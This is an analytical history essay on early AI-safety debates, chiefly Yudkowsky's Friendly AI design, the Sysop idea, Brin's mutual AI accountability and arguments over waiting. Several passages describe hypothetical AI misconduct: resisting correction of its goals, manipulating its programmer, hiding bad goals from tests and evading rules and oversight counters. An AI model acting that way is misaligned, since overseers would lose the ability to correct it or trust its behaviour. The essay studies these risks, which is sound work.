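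An aggressor also has to be able to win. If offense beats defense, it can conquer the polises one after another. Yudkowsky thought that at the limit of technology the advantage "could go either way", and in his story the existing polises survive, while the people outside them die because no guardian protects them. So his conclusion requires the benevolent superintelligences to be unable or unwilling to defend anyone outside their polises, but it doesn't require offense to win everywhere.

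Perfect defenses wouldn't solve the problem either, because a tyrant could use them too. Yudkowsky imagined a polis whose rulers create trillions of conscious beings to torture them. If nobody can break through its defenses, nobody can rescue the victims. He considered this an even worse moral problem than war. It is also awkward for the defense-first position, which assumes that stronger protection makes the world safer, because here it makes the torturers more secure. A Sysop would prevent both disasters by blocking the attacks and the torture.

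### Whether other machines could stop an aggressor

Critics of a single guardian can accept the arithmetic but dispute what happens once an aggressor appears. Suppose there are three superintelligences, each with a 1-in-52 chance of being an aggressor, and any two can restrain the third. People are then in danger only if at least two are aggressors, a chance of about 0.1 percent. A single ruler with the same chance of being bad carries a risk of 1.9 percent. But if one aggressor can defeat the other two, the risk with three machines is 5.7 percent. Whether three machines are safer than one ruler therefore depends on whether two peaceful ones can stop an attacker.

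The science fiction writer David Brin expects that a majority of trusted machines could guard against hostile ones. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, he recommends *reciprocal accountability*, in which AIs of many types and designs compete fairly and watch one another in the open. He thinks this is also the best way people have found to deal with human error and oppression. He worries most about AI that companies develop in secret, such as high-speed share-trading programs, because outsiders can't criticize it.

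In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, Brin argues that people will soon be too slow to catch an AI that lies or cheats, but that other AIs will be fast enough. He therefore wants AIs to compete and to report one another's misconduct. For this to work, each AI must have a separate identity, because a court can't punish an AI that cheats or reward the one that exposed it if nobody can tell one AI from another.

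The Foresight Institute's *mind children* describes a similar hope, that a diversity of "mega minds" will hold each other to account, politely but vigorously. It cites Moravec's earlier book *Mind Children* to show that Brin was not the first to think this way. Drexler had already written in 1986 that people would use intelligent machines "to check and balance one another", as the branches of a government do.

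However, in the next chapter of his book Drexler called a stable balance between rival powers "too much to hope for", because with advanced AI or fast replicators, falling a single day behind could be fatal. He compared the rivals to two gunmen with weapons drawn. They are equally powerful, but whoever shoots first can eliminate the other. He therefore wanted a leading force to keep its lead, with checks and balances inside its own institutions. This is less ambitious than Brin's idea, because a government outside the machines would still be stronger than any of them.

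Brin (2026) also needs a reason for powerful AIs to maintain the balance when one of them sees a chance to take over. He suggests they may find one in the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of alien civilizations when the universe has had so much time to produce them. In his view, most civilizations probably come to be ruled by a few at the top, which makes them stagnant and sterile. He expects intelligent machines to notice the absence of other civilizations and choose diversity to avoid the same fate. This is a guess about how unfamiliar minds would interpret that absence, which has other possible explanations, such as life being rare. A machine that wanted to rule also might not mind a stagnant universe.

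In such a balance, the number of machines matters less than how different they are. If the three superintelligences in the example share one design, they will probably share its faults. The risk then returns to 1.9 percent, and when the fault appears, no majority is left to resist. Brin asks for a diversity of designs, but developers who use similar methods and data may produce less diversity than one would expect from the number of products.

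Even very different machines might hold one another to account without protecting people. They could punish theft from other machines but ignore theft from humans, much as kings have respected one another's borders while mistreating their own subjects. To protect people, Brin's rules of fair competition would have to cover crimes against them, and enough of the machines would have to care about enforcing those rules.

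### A ruler that nobody can correct

The objection to the Sysop, which is much older than computers, is that a guardian strong enough to prevent every crime could also commit any crime. The Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* adds that any effort to build a ruling AI with human values could also help people who want one with other values, because the methods for taking control of the solar system would be largely the same.

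Yudkowsky answered that people fear power because they live among humans, who evolved a tendency to abuse it because doing so helped their ancestors. An AI would have no such ancestors. He therefore saw no good reason for a Friendly AI not to race toward superintelligence and as much material power as it could get. He admitted that this conclusion depends strictly on the claim that only humans can be corrupted by power.

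The claim may well be true, at least of an AI that doesn't learn its behavior from humans. But a ruler can do great harm without becoming corrupt. Suppose the Sysop's idea of harm is slightly wrong from the start, so that it counts all risky surgery as assault. It would block such surgery throughout the solar system while still trying to protect people. Patients could not move to another country or vote for another Sysop, and nobody could build a rival. With several guardians, people harmed by one guardian's mistake might at least find refuge with another guardian.

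A single guardian therefore reduces the number of cards people have to draw, but their safety depends entirely on the one they do draw. Yudkowsky accepted this. He thought the answer was to design the machine's goals so carefully that the chance of an aggressor was far below 1 in 52. If designers can do that, the argument against many guardians also becomes weaker. If each of 52 independent superintelligences had a one-in-a-million chance of being an aggressor, the chance that at least one was would be about 1 in 19,000.

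Brin's proposal comes closest to avoiding the need for trust. A selfish AI may expose a rival's fraud because it gains from the rival's disgrace, and if people can check its evidence, they don't have to believe anything else it says. That could work well while people still understand the evidence and have the power to act on it. But Brin designed his system for a time when people can't keep up with the machines. If two machines then accuse each other of treachery, people will have to trust a third to tell them which is right.

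The other proposals need a trustworthy machine from the start. Drexler's shield has to come from an honest designer, and Hibbard's regulators need guards that really comply. A second guard to watch the first helps if the second is more reliable or has different faults, but at some point people have to rely on a machine because of its goals.

Yudkowsky argued that AI differs from other dangerous technologies because its makers can give it a conscience. He thought a safe AI would do more to protect people from nanotechnology than safe nanotechnology would do to protect them from AI, so he wanted researchers to work on Friendly AI first.

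## Friendly AI: designing the machine's goals

Hibbard's guards and the Sysop would both need good motives, so somebody first had to work out how to give them to a machine. Yudkowsky attempted this in *Creating Friendly AI*, a design of more than 200 pages that he published in June 2001. Four years later, Kurzweil wrote that no purely technical strategy could work against strong AI. Yudkowsky's design was a technical strategy, but it relied on the machine's goals and hardly at all on barriers. Yudkowsky also opposed regulation and relinquishment. He argued that people should develop Friendly AI soon, but abandoned that argument in late 2002.

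### Why barriers come too late

Yudkowsky wanted AI designers to plan for the worst case, as engineers do. He explained that planners forecasting a toll bridge's income are cautious when they assume half as many drivers as expected, while engineers deciding how strong to make the bridge are cautious when they assume ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. He wanted AI designers to assume that the AI will reach superintelligence within weeks or hours, that it will have its own nanotechnology, and that nobody will be able to shut it down. Under those assumptions, a safeguard that works only while the AI is weak or misinformed would fail.

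Like Kurzweil, Yudkowsky believed that a greater intelligence would get around any barrier, but he concluded that engineers should work on the AI's goals. His maxim was "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." He thought most people approached AI with an *adversarial attitude*. They imagined a prisoner or a resentful servant, partly because of films and partly because humans had evolved to watch one another for signs of betrayal. So they added layers of safeguards against events that could happen only long after the AI had started to go wrong.

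Suppose programmers forbid an AI to copy itself to other computers, even though its goals give it good reasons to. It will look for a way around the rule, so they add a second rule to protect the first. The AI may then conclude that both rules are foolish, so the programmers also have to restrict what it thinks about. Every improvement in its reasoning is now a threat to the programmers. Yudkowsky called this the "Adversarial Swamp" and thought that nobody who entered it would get out.

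Many people worried that an AI would misread its instructions, as in old stories where a man asks a djinn for a long life and becomes a giant tortoise, or a golem polishes the dishes until they are as thin as paper. Yudkowsky replied that someone who decides to cross the street doesn't worry that she will do it by paving over the street. She understands her own intention and needs no list of exceptions. He therefore wanted the AI to have the intention itself, not just an order from someone else. The example shows that a mind can interpret its own wishes sensibly, but not how to build such a mind, because the pedestrian already has the common sense and human wishes that engineers would have to supply.

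Yudkowsky still wanted safeguards, provided the AI could agree with them. Radiation can flip a bit in a computer's memory, which might change the AI's goals. A Friendly AI would want to prevent this as much as its programmers did, so it would help them.

### What the machine wants, and why

In this design, the AI pursues *supergoals* for their own sake and *subgoals* only because it expects them to lead to something else. Friendliness is the only supergoal. The AI tries to improve itself, for example, only because it predicts that a more capable Friendly AI will do more good.

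A subgoal gets its value from the goal it serves. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an action has a value of 14.81 units, and an earlier event has an 83 percent chance of making the action possible, so the event is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29 units. If the AI learns that the event no longer helps, the event loses this value. People often stay attached to money or power long after forgetting what they wanted it for, but an AI that followed this rule would not.

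Yudkowsky's working definition of Friendliness was avoiding and preventing involuntary pain, death and alteration, and trying to fulfill people's requests. He thought this list mattered less than most people supposed. The programmers would almost certainly make mistakes in it, so it was more important to build an AI that could learn a better list and would want to.

### Goals that can be wrong

An AI that is sure of its goals has a reason to resist correction. Suppose it has three supergoals, and its programmers decide that the third was a mistake. If it lets them delete that goal, its later self will pursue only the other two. By its present standards, that future is worse than one in which it pursues all three, so it stops them, even if it has no ambition or hatred of people.

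Telling the AI to satisfy its programmers doesn't solve the problem. Yudkowsky imagined a programmer who tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer, and refuses to change this goal because it is sure of it. In a second version, the AI's highest goal is for the programmer to be satisfied with its goals. It accepts his correction, but then works out that it could satisfy him far more by rewiring his brain.

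Yudkowsky's solution was *external reference semantics*. The AI treats "Friendliness" as the name of something outside itself that it knows only imperfectly, and it treats its current goals as hypotheses about what that thing is. A programmer's correction is then evidence that those hypotheses are wrong, and the AI has no more reason to defend its errors than a traveler has to defend the errors in her map.

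He worked through an example using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The AI is considering an action that it thinks is 90 percent likely to be Friendly. It imagines 100,000 possible worlds and sorts them by whether the action is Friendly and what the programmer says about it.

| What the programmer says | Worlds where the action is Friendly | Worlds where it is not | Chance that it is Friendly |
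|---|---|---|---|
| "It is Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| "It is unFriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

One remark from the programmer nearly settles whether an action is good, even when it contradicts what the AI believed. Silence is slight evidence that the action is good, because programmers are more likely to speak up about something bad.

The AI also has a reason to consult its programmers. If a plan has a 90 percent chance of meeting the AI's current description of Friendliness, and that description has a 90 percent chance of being right, the plan has only an 81 percent chance of being Friendly. Learning more about Friendliness helps the AI choose better plans, which gives it a reason to keep its programmers able to inform it. In the last version of the story about the parents, the AI again suspects that it should copy the programmer across the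 universe. It checks with him first, because a few seconds' delay would do little harm, whereas a mistake could destroy the Midwest.

This works only if the AI believes that its programmers know about Friendliness, and a young AI believes so because they told it. Yudkowsky accepted that this was circular. If a more mature AI reads about human nature and decides there is a 0.2 percent chance that its programmers are badly deluded, nothing they say can raise its confidence in them above 99.8 percent. Yudkowsky accepted this limit, but he worried more about the programmers deliberately lying on some basic point, because an AI that discovered the lie would have reason to doubt everything else they had taught it.

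A superintelligence may also reach what Yudkowsky called the "Bayesian Boundary", where it can predict anything its programmers might say and so learns nothing from hearing it. If they shouted at it to stop, it would already have taken their objection into account. Yudkowsky did not regard this as fatal, since a well-designed AI would follow the instructions it predicted they would give for good reasons. But the AI would also decide which of their reasons were good, and if it judged wrongly, the programmers could no longer correct it by objecting.

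### The reasons behind the goals

Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to learn how people arrive at moral judgments as well as the judgments themselves. He called anything that helps produce a moral belief a *shaper*. Moral equality is a shaper, and so is the more basic expectation that treating people differently requires a reason. An AI that had learned these shapers could reject a proposal to give half as much weight to requests from people whose surnames begin with P, even if nobody had ever mentioned surnames to it.

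An AI that learned the reasons behind its teachers' conclusions could also correct their mistakes. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two parties fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on, although both ultimately want fewer accidents. An AI that learned only one party's conclusion might repeat that party's mistake, but if it also learned the reason, it could count accidents to check whether the conclusion was right.

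Programmers can't always explain their judgments. Yudkowsky called a judgment whose reasons are partly unknown an *anchor*. Suppose a programmer is sure that an action is wrong but gives a bad argument against it. The AI would reject the argument but keep the judgment while it looked for a better reason. He called this combined method *shaper/anchor semantics*.

The programmers might also have made a mistake in the method itself. Yudkowsky therefore proposed *causal validity semantics*, in which the AI examines the whole process that produced it and tries to undo the accidents. Someone who means to type "friendly" and sees "frqendly" on the screen deletes the q because they didn't intend it. The AI would likewise try to correct a bug in its program, or a design that failed to do what its designers intended. It could even give up causal validity semantics if the programmers later realized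 they should never have used it.

The method relies on the rule that "Effects cannot have greater validity than their causes." Yudkowsky conceded that the rule has no starting point. If the AI traces its purpose back through its programmers to the chemicals from which life evolved, it reaches causes that had no purpose. The rule would then imply that nothing is valid. Yudkowsky answered that the rule would then eliminate itself too.

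A more practical difficulty is that the AI has to recognize which goals are wrong. The typist can spot the stray q because she knows the word. Similarly, the AI can spot a bad goal only if it already understands fairly well what its makers intended, or would have intended if they had thought more clearly. Yudkowsky expected people's moral reasoning to agree enough at a deep level to make this possible. He predicted that two AIs with different teachers would end up much closer in outlook than the teachers were. He gave psychological reasons, such as that people justify themselves to strangers by appealing to principles everybody shares. But no one had built such an AI, so he could not test the prediction.

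### Slowing down when growth runs ahead

An AI might become capable of a hard takeoff, or very rapid self-improvement, before anyone had finished designing its goals. Yudkowsky pointed out that the timing depends on computing power and the AI's skill at rewriting its own program, not on how much it has learned about Friendliness. He therefore proposed a *controlled ascent*, in which the AI pauses to let its programmers catch up.

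Suppose the AI normally makes about 1,000 improvements to itself a day. A counter records them, and the programmers regularly press a button to confirm that they have been watching and that the AI still looks all right. Below 50,000 unwatched improvements, or about fifty normal days' work, the AI gives each further step of long-term growth a value of, say, +1,000. Above 50,000, the value falls to −100, so the AI stops working on its own growth and calls the programmers. It may still keep learning automatically, so at a second threshold of 51,000 the value falls to −10,000 and the AI goes into stasis until the programmers arrive.

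The units are arbitrary, but the sizes matter. At −100, the AI has a mild reason not to grow and can continue its other work, but at −10,000 the reason is strong enough for it to suspend that work too.

Self-improvement is only a subgoal, so its value to the AI can change from positive to negative. The AI expects growth under guidance to make it a better Friendly AI, but if it grows without guidance, it may carry an unnoticed mistake into every later version of itself. The improvements it has already made keep their value, so it doesn't try to undo them.

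An ordinary absence by the programmers would not push the counter to its first threshold. If they took two weeks off, the AI would normally make 14,000 improvements, which is too few to reach it. At 10,000 improvements an hour, the AI would reach it in five hours.

Yudkowsky had not given up barriers completely. For an AI of intermediate ability, he added ordinary code that would shut it down at 51,050 improvements, regardless of its goals. He allowed this only if a more mature AI could look back and agree that its earlier version had needed it.

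The counter would miss some dangerous cases. It counts a great discovery and a trivial adjustment as one improvement each, and an AI might become generally intelligent within its first 50,000 improvements. Yudkowsky admitted both problems but thought even a simple counter would provide 90 percent of the benefit for 10 percent of the effort. The counter also depends on the people pressing the button, who may see nothing wrong because they don't understand what has changed.

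Yudkowsky also wanted the pause to be short if other projects were close behind, because a careless project might overtake the careful one. The time programmers had to examine the AI would then depend on how close their competitors were, even if the work needed much longer.

### Whether anyone could check the result

Yudkowsky had no working system to test the design on. His diagrams showed goals as neat boxes, but he warned that a single box might stand for a complicated mass of memories and abstracted experience, which nobody in 2001 knew how to program. He explained how a mind with humanlike understanding could handle its goals, but left it to someone else, or to a later stage of the project, to produce that understanding.

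He did propose testing the finished AI in a *wisdom tournament*, where programmers would ask it to make moral decisions with half its mind switched off, with false information, or with deliberate errors in its program. If it still chose well under conditions "that would have broken Gandhi", they could trust it in easier ones.

Such a test could reveal confusion or fragile goals, but it wouldn't necessarily expose deception. Yudkowsky wanted designers to assume that an AI could probably hide unFriendly thoughts if it tried. An AI with bad goals that knew it was being tested would have a strong reason to behave well. The designers would have to trust the process that produced the AI, because they could not confirm its goals from the outside.

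He was optimistic that Friendliness would add little work. He expected even a rushed project to spend at least ten times as many hours on the rest of the AI as on Friendliness. If the AI took 1,000 programmer-years, for example, Friendliness would take no more than 100. He thought a rival who skipped it would gain little, since differences in money and talent would probably matter more.

Much of Yudkowsky's strategy depends on this estimate. If safety adds little work, careful developers can win the race. If it takes longer than building the AI, they will lose unless everyone else waits. He called the estimate a prediction of his theory and acknowledged an exception. With enough computing power, developers could create an AI by artificial evolution, and Friendliness would then take most of the programmers' effort. He thought people might survive ten leading projects in that situation, but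 not a hundred.

### Against regulation and relinquishment

In his chapter on policy, Yudkowsky rejected regulation. He expected Congress to demand "unbreakable" rules like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, because such rules sound reassuring. Programmers would then have to use the adversarial methods that he thought would fail.

Yudkowsky also doubted that a court could check whether developers had complied. An inspector can tell whether a nanomachine encrypts its copying instructions, but not whether programmers were honest with themselves when they taught an AI about morality. He compared such a law to one requiring modular code, in which each part does a separate job. Programmers who don't understand the idea will write code that only looks modular.

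This is a serious objection to regulation, but it is also a problem for Yudkowsky, because if no outsider can tell whether a project has succeeded, everyone else has to trust the programmers. He preferred to rely on the smartest researchers having the most advanced projects, and hoped that they would also be the best at Friendliness. He conceded that a project could instead lead because it had more money.

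Yudkowsky argued against relinquishment, repeating much of what Kurzweil and More had said about enforcement. He noted that Joy repeatedly wrote that "we" must give up these technologies, as if humanity could decide this together. Yudkowsky suggested trying relinquishment first with nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. He also thought a delay made sense only if it justified letting a state or faction that ignored the ban get the technology first.

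Yudkowsky's argument about computing power was newer. As computers improve, developers can build an AI with less insight by using brute force, but they still need as much insight to make it Friendly. People who could build an AI on slow computers would have to understand minds extremely well, so they might also manage to give it good goals, whereas much faster computers would let less capable people build one. Yudkowsky expected computers to keep improving during a ban on AI, so he thought a ban would eventually make matters worse.

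A ban on building AI could in principle give researchers more time to study its goals. Yudkowsky expected the opposite, because he thought a ban would take AI projects out of public view and cripple the spread of ideas about Friendliness. He may be right about a hostile ban on the entire subject, but his argument applies less obviously to a pause that continues to fund safety research.

He recommended *selective support*, choosing the technology you want to arrive first and trying to speed it up. Each new supporter helps a little, whereas a ban achieves nothing until its advocates have political power. He asked readers to support the Friendly AI work of his employer, the Singularity Institute, or to make independent efforts. He was therefore not a neutral judge of whose work to speed up, though this doesn't make his argument wrong.

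Friendly AI began with the same opposition to restraint as the defense-first position. Kurzweil and More feared that a ban would slow the people building defenses, while Yudkowsky feared it would slow those trying to make the dangerous machine itself safe.

### Which technology should come first

Yudkowsky wanted Friendly AI to arrive before advanced nanotechnology because he expected safe AI to help more with nanotechnology than nanotechnology would help with safe AI. Nanotechnology might even speed up dangerous AI by providing better computers.

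Suppose AI and nanotechnology each carry a 20 percent risk of disaster if developed first. If a safe AI would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 1 percent, developing AI first carries a total risk of 1 − 0.8 × 0.99, or about 21 percent. If safe nanotechnology would cut the risk from AI only to 18 percent, developing nanotechnology first carries a total risk of 1 − 0.8 × 0.82, or about 34 percent, so it is better to develop AI first.

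But developers may have to hurry to build AI before nanotechnology, and hurrying could make AI more dangerous. If haste raises the risk from AI from 20 to 40 percent, the total risk becomes about 41 percent, and nanotechnology should come first. In this example, the advantage of putting AI first disappears once the risk from AI reaches about 34 percent. The argument therefore needs an estimate of how much danger haste adds, as well as a comparison of the benefits.

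In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom recommended a more general version of this approach, which he called *differential technological development*. It means trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the danger from others. Yudkowsky's selective support corresponds to the second half of this advice.

AI is difficult to place in Bostrom's scheme because superintelligence is both a leading danger and a possible remedy for the greatest danger, misuse of nanotechnology. As Yudkowsky noted, Bostrom listed eleven ways in which intelligent life might come to a sudden end, roughly in order of probability, with misuse of nanotechnology first and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. Someone can accept Bostrom's principle and still not know whether to speed AI up or slow it down, because that depends on how likely the developers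 are to get its goals right.

### Leitl's case for waiting

In April 2001, Eugene Leitl argued with Yudkowsky on a mailing list that the goals would make little difference. He expected AIs that were large, fast and growing exponentially to be dangerous whatever their goals, and he thought evolution would soon give them agendas of their own. He did not claim to be certain, but he thought a more than negligible chance of catastrophe was reason enough for caution, and he asked whether AI enthusiasts let their children play "soccer on a minefield". He agreed with Joy about the danger but asked only that developers "hold the horses until we're ready".

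In his reply of April 30, Yudkowsky argued that people who can't tolerate any risk to humanity's survival may end up choosing a larger one. He compared a 20 percent risk with a gamble that offers a 1 percent chance of no risk and a 99 percent chance of a 60 percent risk, for a total risk of 59.4 percent. Someone who regards every such risk as equally unacceptable may choose the gamble because only it offers any hope of complete safety, although it is almost three times as dangerous.

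The arithmetic is correct, but Yudkowsky gave no source for the numbers. About six weeks later, in *Creating Friendly AI*, he used different ones. He gave avoiding the risk a 5 percent chance of success and put the risk after failure at 90 percent, for a total risk of 85.5 percent, compared with the same 20 percent as before. The examples illustrate a mistake people can make, but they don't show that Joy or Leitl had made it.

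Restraint is safer under other assumptions. If a failed attempt raises the risk from 20 percent to 60 percent, restraint is the safer choice when its chance of success is above two-thirds. If a failed attempt leaves the risk at 20 percent, even a 1 percent chance of success slightly reduces the total risk. So the most important question is how much more dangerous the world becomes when restraint fails. Yudkowsky thought it would become much more dangerous, because secretive groups would develop the technology. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish a figure of 60 percent.

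The comparison also leaves out Leitl's request that developers wait, and waiting could reduce the 20 percent risk from AI. Suppose ten years of research would halve that risk to 10 percent, while nanotechnology and all other dangers posed a 0.5 percent risk each year. The total risk would be about 14 percent, so waiting would be safer. If the other dangers came to 2 percent a year, the total would be about 26 percent, and waiting would be worse. The two choices would be equally risky at about 1.2 percent a year.

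Yudkowsky had explained in detail how slowing down increases risk, with claims about computing power, rival projects and nanotechnology. He would not agree to wait unless Leitl explained in equal detail how slowing down reduces risk. But Yudkowsky's more detailed argument could still be wrong, and most of his claims were forecasts that nobody could yet check. It is also fair to ask why the burden of proof should fall on Leitl for wanting to wait, when Yudkowsky was proposing to take a risk on behalf of everyone alive.

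### What Yudkowsky gave up

Yudkowsky came to share much of Leitl's caution. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) described realizing in late 2002 that the AI he had proposed building in 1997 could have killed everyone. He also rejected the careful arguments he had made since 1997 for going ahead at full speed. He had recognized the problem of Friendly AI by 2001, but he had not believed deep down that he could fail.

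His new rule was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." He explained it with Leitl's image of a minefield, writing that the many clever arguments for stepping on ground that may contain a landmine sound much less clever after the explosion. He had also come to distrust comparisons with other projects, since even the most careful project in the world might not be careful enough.

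In the essay, Yudkowsky rejected his earlier willingness to go ahead without complete knowledge, and with it the speed his policy chapter had recommended. The essay does not refute the 2001 design piece by piece. He still wanted to build Friendly AI, but he now thought he was not ready to write the code.

Yudkowsky had meanwhile revised his account of what a Friendly AI should aim at. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, published in 2004, he distinguished what people ask for from what they would want if they understood more. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helpful friend who knows this might give him box B. Yudkowsky extended the idea to humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more the people they wished they were. It would act where these wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

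This is a better answer than the 2001 list to anyone who asks why a few programmers should decide what is good. But Fred can open box B and see that his friend was right. If an AI tells people that wiser versions of themselves would welcome some enormous change, they can't become wiser first to check. They might also disagree permanently about important questions, or reach different conclusions depending on what they learned first. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* also describes a goal, so engineers would still have to find out how to make a machine pursue it.

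By 2008 Yudkowsky also wanted much stronger evidence than a wisdom tournament could provide. In a comment under his essay, he asked for a precise definition of Friendliness from the designers and a mathematical proof that the AI had this property at the start, assuming its chips worked correctly. The designers would also need a formal theory of how the AI makes decisions about changing itself. He did not claim this would bring certainty. As with any proof, people would still have to make sure they had written down the right statement.

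The AI researcher Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, replied that this strategy was risky. He expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably finish too late to make a difference. He also thought researchers would miss important problems if they had no particular AI design to study. He aimed instead to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, since that was probably the one that would matter.

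Yudkowsky answered that Friendliness rules out many designs from the start, so developers can't add it to a finished AI. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, argued that there is no point in being first to build a machine that will kill everyone. Both are reasons for a careful group not to join the race with an unsafe design. But if Legg was right about the time required, the 2001 estimate was too low by a factor of more than ten, and a careful group could not expect to win. Yudkowsky's new rule applied only to his own project, so it would protect people only if the other developers also waited.

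## From Friendly AI to alignment research

Friendly AI predates Kurzweil's concession, so it could not have been a response to it. Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001, and Kurzweil made his concession in a 2005 book that cites Yudkowsky's proposals.

A looser connection is still possible, because Yudkowsky might have noticed before Kurzweil did that defenders had no answer to a smarter opponent. In a series of autobiographical posts in September 2008, he wrote that he had come to doubt defense early on, but that at first this only made him want to build AI faster.

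### How Yudkowsky came to the problem

At eleven, Yudkowsky expected to spend his life on nanotechnology. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he writes that in 1996 he came across the idea of an *intelligence explosion*, in which machines smarter than people design still smarter ones, and decided to work on that instead. When someone asked how he knew a superintelligence would be moral, he thought the answer was obvious. He had worked out his own ethics by thinking, so he assumed a mind that thought better would have better ethics. If that were true, nobody would need to give the machine good goals.

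Yudkowsky's doubts about defense began with an argument over nanotechnology in 1997 or 1998, which he recalls in *Raised in Technophilia*. Other enthusiasts claimed that defense against hostile nanomachines would be easy, and some talked of unassailable diamond-like walls. Yudkowsky replied that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon and that offense had been ahead of defense since 1945. He added that people couldn't even secure computer networks, where they can observe and control every one and zero. By the end of the argument, he realized for the first time that intelligent life might not survive.

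Yudkowsky had rejected the defense-first position on nanotechnology about two years before Kurzweil and More replied to Joy. He concluded that people should build AI at full speed so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. He had wanted to do this anyway, and looking back in 2008, he thought he had only found a new reason for it. He still took it for granted that the AI would be good. Even after he accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, he wrote, "I still believed the Singularity was invulnerable."

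Nick Bostrom pointed out the flaw in this at the time. Yudkowsky (1998) quoted and answered him in a mailing-list message of December 6, 1998. Bostrom had written that some very intelligent people are very wicked, and that a mind can recognize what is good without being motivated to do it. He wanted developers to build strong moral drives into superintelligences, along with a moral system that places great value on human survival. Bostrom had thus described the central idea of Friendly AI sixteen months before Joy's essay and two and a half years before Yudkowsky's book.

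Yudkowsky called building values into an AI "exactly the wrong answer". He expected programmers to get the values wrong. If they told a machine to value human survival but defined "human" too rigidly, it might keep people alive for trillions of years and forbid them to change themselves, even to relieve their boredom. He thought programmers should tell the AI to look for correct answers and leave the values to it. He put the chance that built-in values would lead to paradise at about one percent.

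The worry about rigid definitions was a good one, and Yudkowsky kept it when he changed his mind about the rest. His 2001 design tried to address this problem by letting an AI treat its goals as hypotheses that its programmers could correct.

Yudkowsky changed his mind in 2000, for a reason that has little to do with defense, as he recounts in *That Tiny Note of Discord*. He believed he had proved that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do if anything was right at all. But his proof didn't cover the possibility that nothing is right. He realized that even then, some people would prefer that an AI not kill them. They would have a reason to oppose his project and support a different one, and he hated the idea of people fighting over superintelligence. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who funded the Singularity Institute and would probably rather stay alive even if life were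 meaningless. So he began working out how to write a fallback morality into an AI.

In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky describes Friendly AI as a contingency plan that he added in 2001 to a strategy he had formed without it. He gave up a 1999 plan for an open-source AI "Manhattan Project", but otherwise he still wanted to move as fast as possible. He wrote that he should have rethought everything, but instead he went back over the standard arguments against relinquishment.

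Yudkowsky recorded these memories at least seven years later, and he was using his mistakes to teach lessons about reasoning, so he may have made the story neater than it was. But the 1998 message shows that he did reject built-in values then, even though he already knew about the danger of hostile nanomachines. Joy's essay came out the same year he changed his mind, and the 2001 book replies to it. The essay may have made the subject feel more urgent, though Yudkowsky's account of the change doesn't mention it.

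### What he shared with the defenders

Yudkowsky belonged to the same circle as the people who wanted shields against nanotechnology. When the Singularity Institute released a preliminary version of its Friendly AI proposal, the Foresight Institute announced it, called Yudkowsky a Senior Associate, and invited discussion at Foresight's next gathering. Drexler, who had proposed the active shield and was then Foresight's chairman, endorsed the finished book, *Creating Friendly AI*. In his endorsement, printed at the front, he credited the Singularity Institute with beginning to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots in the picture of humanity's future".

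Drexler had planned to rely on intelligent machines to design his shields, so he had good reason to want somebody to work on their motives. His remark is good evidence that at least one leading advocate of defense saw a gap. It shows why he welcomed the book, but Yudkowsky may have written it for other reasons.

Outsiders sometimes confused the two groups. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer recalls that a 2008 conversation with Yudkowsky went badly because he had mistaken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil.

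The best evidence for a link is a short paper the Singularity Institute published in 2010, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) began its section on Friendly AI with Joy's call for global restriction. They answered that well-designed AI could bring enormous benefits, and that these benefits, together with AI's competitive advantages, would make a restrictive treaty difficult to enforce. They wrote that the institute had "thus" made Friendly AI its main approach.

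The first half of this argument is the case Kurzweil and More made in 2000, but they went on to recommend better defenses, while the institute recommended Friendly AI. So by 2010 its researchers were presenting Friendly AI as the alternative to relinquishment, though organizations often explain their work to newcomers with reasons they found after they had started. The paper cites Kurzweil's 2005 book only as a source for the word "Singularity" and doesn't mention his concession or the failure of shields.

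On this evidence, the gap in the defense-first argument did not produce the idea of Friendly AI. If someone had shown in 1999 that shields against nanomachines would work perfectly, Yudkowsky would have lost one of his reasons for hurrying, but Bostrom's question about the machine's motives would have been just as pressing. The gap probably mattered more to the idea's readers. Those who had already decided against relinquishment, and who could see that a shield wouldn't stop a superintelligence, had few alternatives to Friendly AI.

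### The chapter that replaced the book

By June 2006, Yudkowsky was circulating a draft that he called the new standard introduction to Friendly AI, and he asked people to link to it instead of the 2001 book. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006) was for readers interested in catastrophes of all kinds, from asteroids to pandemics. The chapter appeared two years later in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). Bostrom and Cirkovic edited the collection for Oxford University Press and thanked Bill Joy in their acknowledgments.

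The chapter contains Yudkowsky's clearest argument against relying on defense. Nanotechnologists usually said people should develop shields before weapons. He replied that a weapon tends to need much less sophistication than a defense against it. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and armies used smallpox as a weapon before anyone had a vaccine. There was still no shield against a nuclear explosion, so nations relied on the threat of retaliation.

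Two of Yudkowsky's three examples show a delay in defense rather than a permanent disadvantage. People eventually got bulletproof vests, and vaccination eradicated smallpox. But a delay is enough to defeat the defense-first position if the first attack can kill everyone, and Kurzweil had accepted in 2005 that the worst attacks could. The examples don't show how long the delay would be in any particular case. They also count against Yudkowsky, since the same reasoning implies that a dangerous AI should be easier to build than a safe one.

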